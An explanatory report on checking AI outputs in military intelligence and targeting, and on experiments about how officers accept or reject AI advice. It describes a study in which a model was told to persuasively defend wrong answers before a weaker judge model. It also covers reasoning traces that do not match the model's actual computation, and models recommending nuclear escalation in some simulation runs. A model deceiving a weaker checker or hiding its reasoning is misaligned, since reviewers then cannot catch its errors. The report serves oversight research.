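A test report gives an officer an error rate for many answers. To check a particular answer, she can use the same AI model again or a different one. This is quick and catches many errors, but models often make the same mistakes. She can also trace each claim to its evidence, which takes longer. For example, if a language model processes 400 reports and its output places an enemy brigade's fuel in a disused brickworks, her staff can read the reports behind that claim.

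### Asking the same model again

Farquhar and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly and treated the spread of its answers as a sign of uncertainty. The staff can also take the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. This works when errors come from the model's random choice of words, because different runs then tend to go wrong in different ways.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested self-consistency, which takes a model's most common answer, on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. An open model, Qwen3-235B, solved each problem 12 times. Its most common answer was right for 11 problems, but at least one of the 12 answers was right for 17. In six cases, the model produced the correct answer but gave a wrong one more often.

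The gap between the accuracy of voting and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt can be much larger. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, stays near 43% accuracy on a set of 128 mathematics problems, although with enough attempts the model solves 98% of them at least once. A single attempt is correct 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 1 − 0.73¹⁰ = 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems, and more attempts at those mostly produce more wrong answers.

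Like the method of Farquhar and colleagues, self-consistency cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

### Critique by a second model

A second model can check the first model's answer to a question, and the argument for it, for faults. It accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest step, and the first model then defends the answer or changes it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, report results for 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as critic. Haiku accepted 108 answers that Sonnet had never changed, and 93.5% of these were right, compared with 51.1% of the other 90. A staff with such a critic could concentrate its own checking on answers that the first model changed or the critic did not accept.

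On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no reason to trust an answer. A stronger pair did better: Gemini 3.1 Pro, as critic, accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and 73% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. A critic will miss errors it lacks the knowledge to recognise, and users cannot tell from its approval alone whether it had that knowledge.

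Adding more judges does not always help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight model judges. Suppose a staff has 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and each judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 30 are persuasive and fool each judge 70% of the time, while the other 20 fool none of the judges. A single judge then accepts on average 45 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so 68% of the accepted answers are right. If the judges' remaining mistakes are independent, the majority of a very large panel accepts all 50 right answers and all 30 persuasive wrong ones, so only 62.5% of the accepted answers are right. Voting lowers this percentage whenever it increases the number of accepted wrong answers by a larger factor than the number of accepted right ones. In this example, the factors are 1.43 and 1.11. Iyengar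 found that real judges met this condition on the mathematics test but not on GPQA.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, such as that the fuel is in the brickworks or that it is in a railway yard, and a person or a third model decides between them. Developers hope that each model will point out the flaws in the other's argument, so that the judge only has to settle a few specific points. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges in earlier experiments were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. With a single model, human judges often went wrong because the model had obscured the relevant evidence.

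Their own experiment covers the single-model version. They gave Sonnet the correct answers to the 198 science questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. Haiku, acting as judge, accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku was also strict with correct answers, which makes these low rates less reassuring. In the ordinary runs it accepted only 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct first answers unchanged.

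A debate between two models cannot bring out evidence that neither has. Both models are using the same 400 reports, so if the brigade moved its fuel last night and no report mentions it, both are wrong, and the judge will still pick one as the winner.

### How often models share their errors

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 wrong answers, and two checkers each miss 10% of them. If they miss answers independently, the first lets 100 through and the second misses 10 of those, so 1% of the errors remain. If both learned from the same data and always miss the same answers, all 100 get past both, which is 10%, and the second checker has added nothing. Most cases lie in between. If each checker misses a share m of the errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

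P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

For m = 10% and ρ = 0.5 this gives 5.5%, so the second checker also misses more than half of the errors that the first one misses. Adding more checkers may not help much. If every available model misses the same 3% of errors and the checkers' misses on the rest are independent, two checkers let 3.5% through, and ten still let 3% through.

Measurements suggest that the overlap between different models' errors is large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more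 errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An army that buys the two best models from rival suppliers may therefore get much less independence than it expects. The paper also found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often did not select the correct answer. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If each model had been right 75% of the time and their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have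 been right about 98% of the time. Equal votes also let weak models outvote strong ones, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) warns that simply averaging the scores of several checkers has the same problem.

Liu got a better result in mathematics. A panel of four models from different developers picked the right answer for all 17 competition problems where at least one of Qwen's 12 attempts was correct. Two models rarely arrive at the same wrong answer in mathematics because it can be almost any number, whereas a legal question offers a few tempting options. Targeting questions also have few possible answers, such as "truck" or "tractor". On a test of general knowledge, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions. Liu's figures outside mathematics need some caution, because the panel scored only 37% on GPQA, while the first answers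 of one of its members, Sonnet 4.6, were correct for 76% of the same questions in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster. But the higher the correlation, the less a commander gains from combining several forecasts. Averaging three forecasts whose errors have the same typical size reduces that size by 32% at a correlation of 0.2, but by only 8% at 0.77.

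### Consistency in crisis simulations

A planner who asks a model for advice only once sees just one of the answers it might have given. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 free-form answers per simulation and scored every pair for difference in meaning. All five models gave answers that differed in substance as well as wording. When the researchers switched off random sampling and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the advice from most models could vary even more. These models are now out of date, but newer ones also vary.

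*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) ran each of its prompts five times on models from eight families. The table shows the shares of prompts for all of them together and for the most and least consistent.

| Result of five identical prompts | All models | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer every time | 43% | 72% | 25% |
| Nuclear action in some runs, none in others | 24% | 13% | 42% |
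| No escalation in some runs, nuclear action in others | 11% | 8% | 23% |

If a model recommends nuclear action in one run out of five and no escalation in the other four, a planner who runs it once has a 20% chance of seeing only the nuclear recommendation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models played eight nations in a 14-day crisis and escalated suddenly and unpredictably. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with human participants and found that both chose more severe actions as a crisis developed. Qwen and Grok varied more across scenarios than the people did.

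A consistent model can still be wrong. One that recommended a nuclear strike every time would be perfectly consistent. Engineers can also make a model give the same answer each time by switching off random sampling, which does not improve its judgement. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) tests consistency by having a model write two true and two false statements about a film and then judge them without the labels. It concludes that a model's picture of a subject can be self-consistent but inaccurate.

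Disagreement between runs is weaker evidence of error in advice than in factual claims, because two different plans may both be sensible. The planner still learns from it that the recommendation depends partly on chance.

### Tracing claims to sources

Source tracing links each claim to the image, intercept or document it rests on, together with its date, so that a person can inspect it. For the fuel depot, the summary and its links might look like this:

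| Claim in the summary | Linked source | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| The brigade moved its fuel on 3 May | Intercepted call, 3 May | The caller mentions fuel but no brigade |
| The fuel is now in the brickworks | Satellite image, 11 March | The image shows tankers but is older than the move |
| Two companies guard the site | Report 412 | The staff has only 400 reports |

A program can catch the invented report by looking up its number. It can also flag any image older than a set limit, which matters because outdated target data have led to mistaken strikes. Checking whether the call supports the claim is harder because someone has to listen to it or read a transcript.

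Invented and wrong references are common when models cite from memory. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal rules their models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. Those models had no access to documents. Systems that retrieve documents before answering can do better, but Manrique and colleagues also cite a study in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.

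Readers cannot rely on a general impression that an answer is well sourced. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model outputs, including advice on whether to engage an approaching ship. About 35 of them (14.6%) seemed plausible, clear and ready to use but gave little information about their sources or assumptions. The raters also agreed poorly on how well an output disclosed its basis, with agreement of 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. With a link to the source, they could have compared it with the claim.

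Checking the original record also works better than comparing reports of it. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model has to state, for example, whether a warehouse has dispatched an order. The model sees three earlier reports, which may be stale or wrong, but not the warehouse's record. The researchers chose the true answer at random, so if all three reports are wrong, the model cannot work out the answer by reasoning. A simple program that reads the record is right every time, provided the record is correct.

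In war, the sources themselves may be false. If the enemy parked dummy tankers at the brickworks and an informant reported them as genuine, every link will lead to a real and recent source that supports the claim. Source tracing also misses evidence that the summary leaves out. If one of the 400 reports says that the tankers are dummies and the summary omits it, every link will still lead to a source that supports the claim. An officer who reads 20 of the reports at random has only a 5% chance of finding that report. Searching for every report that mentions the brickworks would be a better use of her time, although it would miss one that calls the place "the old kilns".

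In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out another limit: retrieval can confirm what the sources say but not how the model reasons from them. One report might say that tankers arrived at the brickworks and another that a fuel convoy left the old depot. The model might then conclude that the brigade moved its fuel to the brickworks, but neither report states this.

### The model's written reasoning

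An officer could also check the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but the warning from Probasco and colleagues about made-up justifications applies to it too. The written reasoning need not match the calculation that determined the answer, and Zhang and colleagues cite research in which it left out factors that had biased the answer. OpenAI's "Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra" (September 2026) reports a decrease in monitorability, which is how well observers can detect a model's behaviour from evidence such as its written reasoning.

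The reasoning can still be useful as an argument. If the model writes that the brickworks is 12 kilometres from the front and that trucks travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would take 18 minutes, an officer can measure the distance on a map and redo the division. If both are right, that step is sound, however the model arrived at it. A mistake in the reasoning is a good reason to re-examine the answer, but even when there are none, the reasoning supports the answer only as far as someone has checked its premises. Experiments can test whether explanations help people catch errors.

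### Dialogue as an interactive proof

In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak checker test the claims of a much more powerful and possibly dishonest prover by asking questions whose answers the checker can verify. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that a conversation between a person and a language model can work the same way. The person does not need to see inside the model or believe its explanations.

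The claim stays fixed. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If time runs out before then, the person rejects the claim, even though it may be true.

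Suppose the claim is that a flight schedule meets all of its 100 requirements. If it is false, at least one requirement is broken, so a check of a randomly chosen requirement has at least a 1 in 100 chance of hitting it. If the person carries out 90% of checks correctly, a faulty schedule passes a round with a probability of at most

1 − 0.9 × 1/100 = 0.991.

The person needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule down to 5%, because 332 is the smallest n for which 0.991ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a review does not fit a limit of 20 rounds. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks, and if the person's mistakes are independent, the chance of missing a broken requirement would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A program could do these checks in under a second. Random checks work better when a faulty answer has many faults. If every faulty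 schedule broke at least 20 of the 100 requirements, 16 passed checks would be enough.

The guarantee holds only if the claim is definitely true or false. Each check that counts as evidence must also have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers, so asking "Are you sure?" adds no evidence. The person's reliability in carrying out the checks must have a known lower limit, even if the model presents its details confusingly. For a true claim to be accepted, the model must also supply usable answers. Each extra round adds another chance of error. If one check in 20 fails by mistake, a correct schedule passes all 16 rounds only 44% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested no human reviewers, and the reliability figures in their examples are assumptions.

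The claim about the fuel depot does not meet these conditions, because nobody can write a complete list of requirements that would make it true. Asking the model for the basis of each statement may expose an error, but nobody knows how likely that is, especially if the enemy has planted evidence. A narrower claim, that every statement in the summary matches its linked report, comes much closer to meeting the conditions. The staff can list the statements, pick some at random and check them against the linked reports.

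## Experiments on how people judge AI advice

Most of the checks described so far leave the final decision to a person, and Zhang and colleagues had to assume how reliable that person is. Psychologists have studied this reliability in experiments since the 1990s and found that people often accept wrong advice from an automated aid, especially when checking it takes a lot of effort. Only a few such experiments have used military participants, and their results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers measured different things.

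### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as the label "military truck" on a farmer's truck. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, such as a family in a courtyard near a target.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick produced both forms of automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulation. Some students had only their instruments, which were always right, and others also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce some events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these, compared with 97% for students without it. Many students also followed wrong recommendations that their instruments contradicted.

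People can also rely on a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's, for example when predicting how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make mistakes chose it less often, even if they had also seen it forecast better than a person.

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and a moderate level of trust does not achieve this. Suppose 95 of a system's 100 labels are right, and an officer who knows this rejects five at random. On average, she will reject 4.75 right labels and 0.25 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but she has made the results worse. To improve them, she needs some way to tell which five labels are wrong.

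### The effort of checking

*Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2016) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically when they had to diagnose a problem and the advice was hard to verify. Researchers had long believed that the bias arose mainly when people did several tasks at once. The paper uses "verification complexity" for the mental effort of checking an answer. A military staff also needs time and information, and the term "verification cost" covers all three. Checking a "truck" label on a clear picture takes a few seconds, but checking the claim about fuel in the brickworks may take an afternoon and a drone flight.

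*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) shows that the effect can be strong even among specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into standard risk categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right, but for only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. All of them could see the images, but the suggestions were still not easy to check because neighbouring categories differ only slightly.

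More accurate systems can make people less careful. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This may be partly because checking becomes less rewarding. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and each check takes ten minutes, an analyst finds about one error every 3.3 hours. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding one error takes almost 170 hours, and few people would stay alert that long.

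A more accurate system can still be safer, even if analysts catch a smaller share of its errors. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and analysts catch half of its errors, 5% of its answers are uncaught errors. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and analysts catch only a tenth of its errors, the figure is 0.9%. The staff therefore acts on fewer wrong answers with the second system, but a commander would be mistaken to believe that human review removes most of that system's errors.

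### When a person and an AI system do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI performed better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where participants chose between options, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the combination tended to outperform both. When the AI alone was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI.

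A simple calculation explains the last result. Suppose there are only two possible answers, an AI system identifies 90% of aircraft correctly, a person working alone identifies 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 63% of cases and both are wrong in 3%. They disagree in the other 34%, which includes the 27% of all cases where the AI system is right and the person is wrong.

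| How the person settles disagreements | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| Always correctly | 97% |
| Always in favour of the AI system | 90% |
| By tossing a coin | 80% |
| Always in favour of her own answer | 70% |

To do better than the AI system alone, she has to choose correctly in more than 27 out of 34 disagreements, or 79%. If she had 90% accuracy and the AI system had 70%, the threshold would be the same, but she would reach it just by keeping her own answers, and each time she rightly changed her mind would be a gain. People who lean towards their own judgement therefore do well with a weaker system and badly with a stronger one.

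These averages do not settle whether an officer should review targets, because they count all errors equally. A reviewer who mistakenly rejects ten lawful strikes and prevents one on a family lowers the pair's accuracy but may still have done her job well. The law also requires people to take precautions, whatever the average. Still, adding a person to an accurate system does not by itself make the decisions more accurate.

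### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the first large experiment on this question in a national security setting. The participants were 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. A guide showed how the two types differed in wing taper, wing tip shape and tail.

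After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft with certainty, but in the harder ones a feature could be completely hidden. After giving a first answer, the participant usually saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The participant then kept or changed the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

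Participants with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about experts. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the source was described also affected the results.

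### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They report that in the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

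They then looked only at trials in which the AI advice was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice results, and participants' background in AI and attitudes to it. The estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the text called the source extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it said the source was still undergoing testing. A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the ratio between the two figures is more informative than their levels. Whether the source was an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to better-tested sources is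 sensible, but it could not help the cadets here, because advice from the "extensively tested" source was wrong just as often.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets attended the same American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a small amount of course credit.

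The most important difference between the cadets and civilians may be skill at the task. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stick with a first answer when advice contradicts it, even if the advice is wrong. The statistical adjustment includes practice results, but five rounds give only a rough measure of a person's skill, so it probably corrects for only part of this difference.

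### Counting the trials

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. These figures depend on which trials the researchers counted. According to the paper, the analysis covers easier rounds in which the AI advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials does not fit this description.

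Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. The expected number of easier trials with AI advice is therefore

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524,

which is close to the 516 that the paper reports. But the advice should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials. If a participant's first answer is right with probability a, and the advice is right half the time, then

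P(contradiction) = ½ × a + ½ × (1 − a) = ½,

however skilled the participant is. That would leave about 262 trials. The civilian figures show the same mismatch, with about 1,560 trials expected before such a filter, 780 after it and 1,592 reported. Counting contradictions over all ten rounds would also give about 524 for the cadets, but the paper limits this analysis to the easier five. The appendix does not give a breakdown that would settle the matter.

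So the reported totals probably include all the easier trials with AI advice. If half of that advice was wrong, the figures are as follows.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials reported | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (half) | 258 | 796 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Cases counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
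| Share of trials with correct advice | 89% | 90% |

Cadets probably rejected correct advice less than 89% of the time. They were good at the task, so their first answer was often already right, and in those cases correct advice gave them no reason to change it. The 229 cases probably include many in which a cadet agreed with the advice.

If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, as the practice results suggest, about 199 of their 258 answers already agreed with the correct advice. In the other 59 cases the cadet was wrong at first, and cadets rejected the correction in about 30 of them. If time pressure had lowered the share of right first answers to 60%, 103 would have been wrong, and cadets would have rejected the correction in about 74 of those cases. The rate of aversion could therefore be anywhere from about half to nearly three quarters of the cases where correct advice could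 have helped. The published percentages are not enough to narrow this range or to show that cadets and civilians were equally averse.

The finding on wrong advice is more robust. If practice results are a fair guide, about 10% of cadets and 35% of civilians who began with the right answer would have abandoned it after wrong AI advice, a wider gap than the published one. But the experiment measures only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the experiment could not measure how often people miss something because the system fails to flag it.

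### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to real targeting. They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

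Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

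These results concern approval rather than accuracy. Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, 80 on military targets and 20 that are mistakes. They approve 70 when the proposals carry a human analyst's name and 60 when they carry an AI system's. The approval rates don't show whether the ten additional refusals were correct. Suspicion of AI prevented ten wrong strikes if those refusals were all among the 20 mistakes, but none if they were all among the 80 sound proposals.

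It is therefore unclear whether closing the gap was an improvement. The extra detail may have helped participants recognise sound proposals, or it may have made every proposal look more convincing. An experiment can separate these effects only if some proposals are wrong and contain clues to the error that a careful reader could find. Researchers would then compare how many wrong proposals people approve with and without the detail.

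Comparing responses to human and AI advice also cannot rule out automation bias, because officers could trust AI less than a human analyst and still rely on it too much. If they approved 14 of the 20 mistakes when a human analyst proposed them and 12 when an AI system did, they would be more sceptical of AI but still approve most of its errors. The experiment does make it less plausible that military personnel defer to a recommendation because it comes from a computer. Shereshevsky points out that legal and ethical scholars often assume this without empirical evidence.

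### Australian trainee officers

In one experiment, labels on video had no detectable effect. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each participant played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in each of which a stranger appeared, and either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed them to shoot only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

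In one series of clips, the stranger, in military or civilian clothes, came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, not always correct, and others had none. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that participants relied on what they saw for themselves.

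They describe the right decisions in these scenes as obvious, but their own estimates suggest otherwise for the first series. They used a statistical model that relates the features of a clip to the chance of a correct decision. If its coefficients are in the usual logit form, the average for the sharper clips is 0.84, and the camera changes it by −1.72. This gives

p(correct | camera) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.84 − 1.72))) ≈ 29%.

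For the rifle, the same formula with +1.72 gives 93%. Participants fired at most of the people who carried a camera. In the second series, they were right about 96% of the time when the stranger had a gun and 94% when the stranger had a phone. Correct labels could therefore improve accuracy only slightly in the second series, but in the first they could have prevented many wrong shots.

The experiment was small enough that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from correct labels, such as a rise of five percentage points in the share of correct decisions. For the sharper clips in the first series, the estimated effect of correct labels is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to +0.41. From an average of 70% correct decisions, this interval corresponds to a range of 61% to 78%.

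The participants also had good reason to ignore the labels, although Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may rely on AI too little. The researchers had told participants that labels could be wrong, and about half of them were. A label that is right half the time on a question with two answers contains no information. Participants might have behaved differently with a system they knew to be right 95% of the time.

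### What senior US officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which shows people descriptions whose features vary at random. One description might combine a precise system with close human control and international oversight, and another might leave out one of these. A researcher can then compare answers across many combinations to estimate how much each feature matters.

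The officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, and was subject to international oversight and some human control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict claims that military personnel uncritically defer to machines.

His survey asked officers about systems described on paper. He defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but a survey records only an intention. An officer can sincerely prefer systems under human control and still approve a wrong recommendation at the end of a night shift. The survey is more useful for predicting which systems officers will accept than for estimating how many errors they will catch.

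### Why the results differ

The outcomes that the researchers measured explain much of the apparent conflict.

| Study | Participants | Outcome measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Changing an answer after advice | Reliance varied with knowledge of AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Changing an answer after advice | Cadets accepted wrong advice less often |
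| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approving a strike | Lower approval for AI than for human sources |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainees | Correct decision to shoot or not | No significant effect of labels |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Stated trust | More trust with precision, control and oversight |

These results are compatible. The same officer could trust AI in principle if it is precise and under human control, approve fewer strikes when an AI system proposes them, and still accept some of its wrong labels. Only the experiments with aircraft and with video clips compared participants' decisions with known right answers, so only they can directly measure how often people make mistakes.

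The stakes probably matter too. A wrong answer about a drawing of an aircraft harms nobody, but approving a strike with many civilian casualties would be a grave decision even in a simulation, and refusing is an easy way to deal with doubt. *Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) reports a related effect in an experiment with 432 employees. When AI advice conflicted with their own judgement, the employees felt more cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding incompatible beliefs, and became more averse to AI. The conflict caused more discomfort when the decision was critical.

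However, high stakes do not always make people sceptical of AI. Radiologists know how much a missed cancer matters, and they still followed wrong suggestions. They may have differed from the cadets because the advice they received was harder to check. A cadet who doubts the advice on an aircraft can compare three features with a guide, but a radiologist has no such guide for deciding between two similar categories. If this is right, officers should be better at catching a wrong "truck" label on a clear image than a wrong claim that someone is a combatant. None of the military experiments tested this directly, for instance by giving the same people both an easy-to-check task and a hard-to-check one.

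Time pressure is also difficult to isolate. Participants in the aircraft experiment had no more than 10 seconds for each picture, but the harder rounds also hid features, so comparing easy and hard rounds mixes the two effects. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds, and participants made a decision about one person in each. None of these tasks resembles the situation in press reports about very short reviews in Gaza, in which an officer spends a shift reviewing a long series of targets under pressure to keep up.

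The largest difference from real use may be how often the advice was wrong. Researchers need enough wrong answers to study, which is difficult when errors are rare. If advice were wrong in 1% of cases, 236 cadets with ten rounds each would see only about 24 wrong answers in total, and most cadets would see none. Making the advice wrong half the time produces enough wrong answers, but participants cannot get used to a system that is nearly always right. Since Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias with constantly accurate aids, the cadets' rate of 8.3% may be too low for officers who have used a reliable system for months. To collect 200 wrong answers at an error rate of 1%, researchers would need about 20,000 decisions, or 100 officers who each review 200 cases.

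## Studies of measures that help people catch errors

In an example with invented figures, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, so 50 wrong recommendations pass and the staff loses 90 right ones. The review takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds per case and 333 hours at 20 minutes per case, which is more than eight weeks of full-time work.

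A measure meant to help the reviewer can change the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, the share of right ones she rejects, or the time she needs. The two shares have to be read together. Suppose she reviews 100 wrong and 900 right recommendations, and a warning makes her reject 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Only 40 errors pass, but the staff loses 180 right recommendations. She has become stricter but no better at telling right from wrong, because the gap between the two shares is still 40 percentage points. A reviewer who rejected cases at random would have a gap of zero.

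### Explanations

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch more errors when a system explains its answers, as many developers expect. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right for exactly 75% of the cars, according to three automotive experts. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw two assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical data, and a short explanation for each piece of advice. The results for these two groups, scaled to 1,000 recommendations, fit the review model directly.

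| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 44% | 35% |
| Right advice rejected | 32% | 23% |
| Wrong recommendations that pass, of 250 | 141 | 161 |
| Right recommendations lost, of 750 | 242 | 170 |

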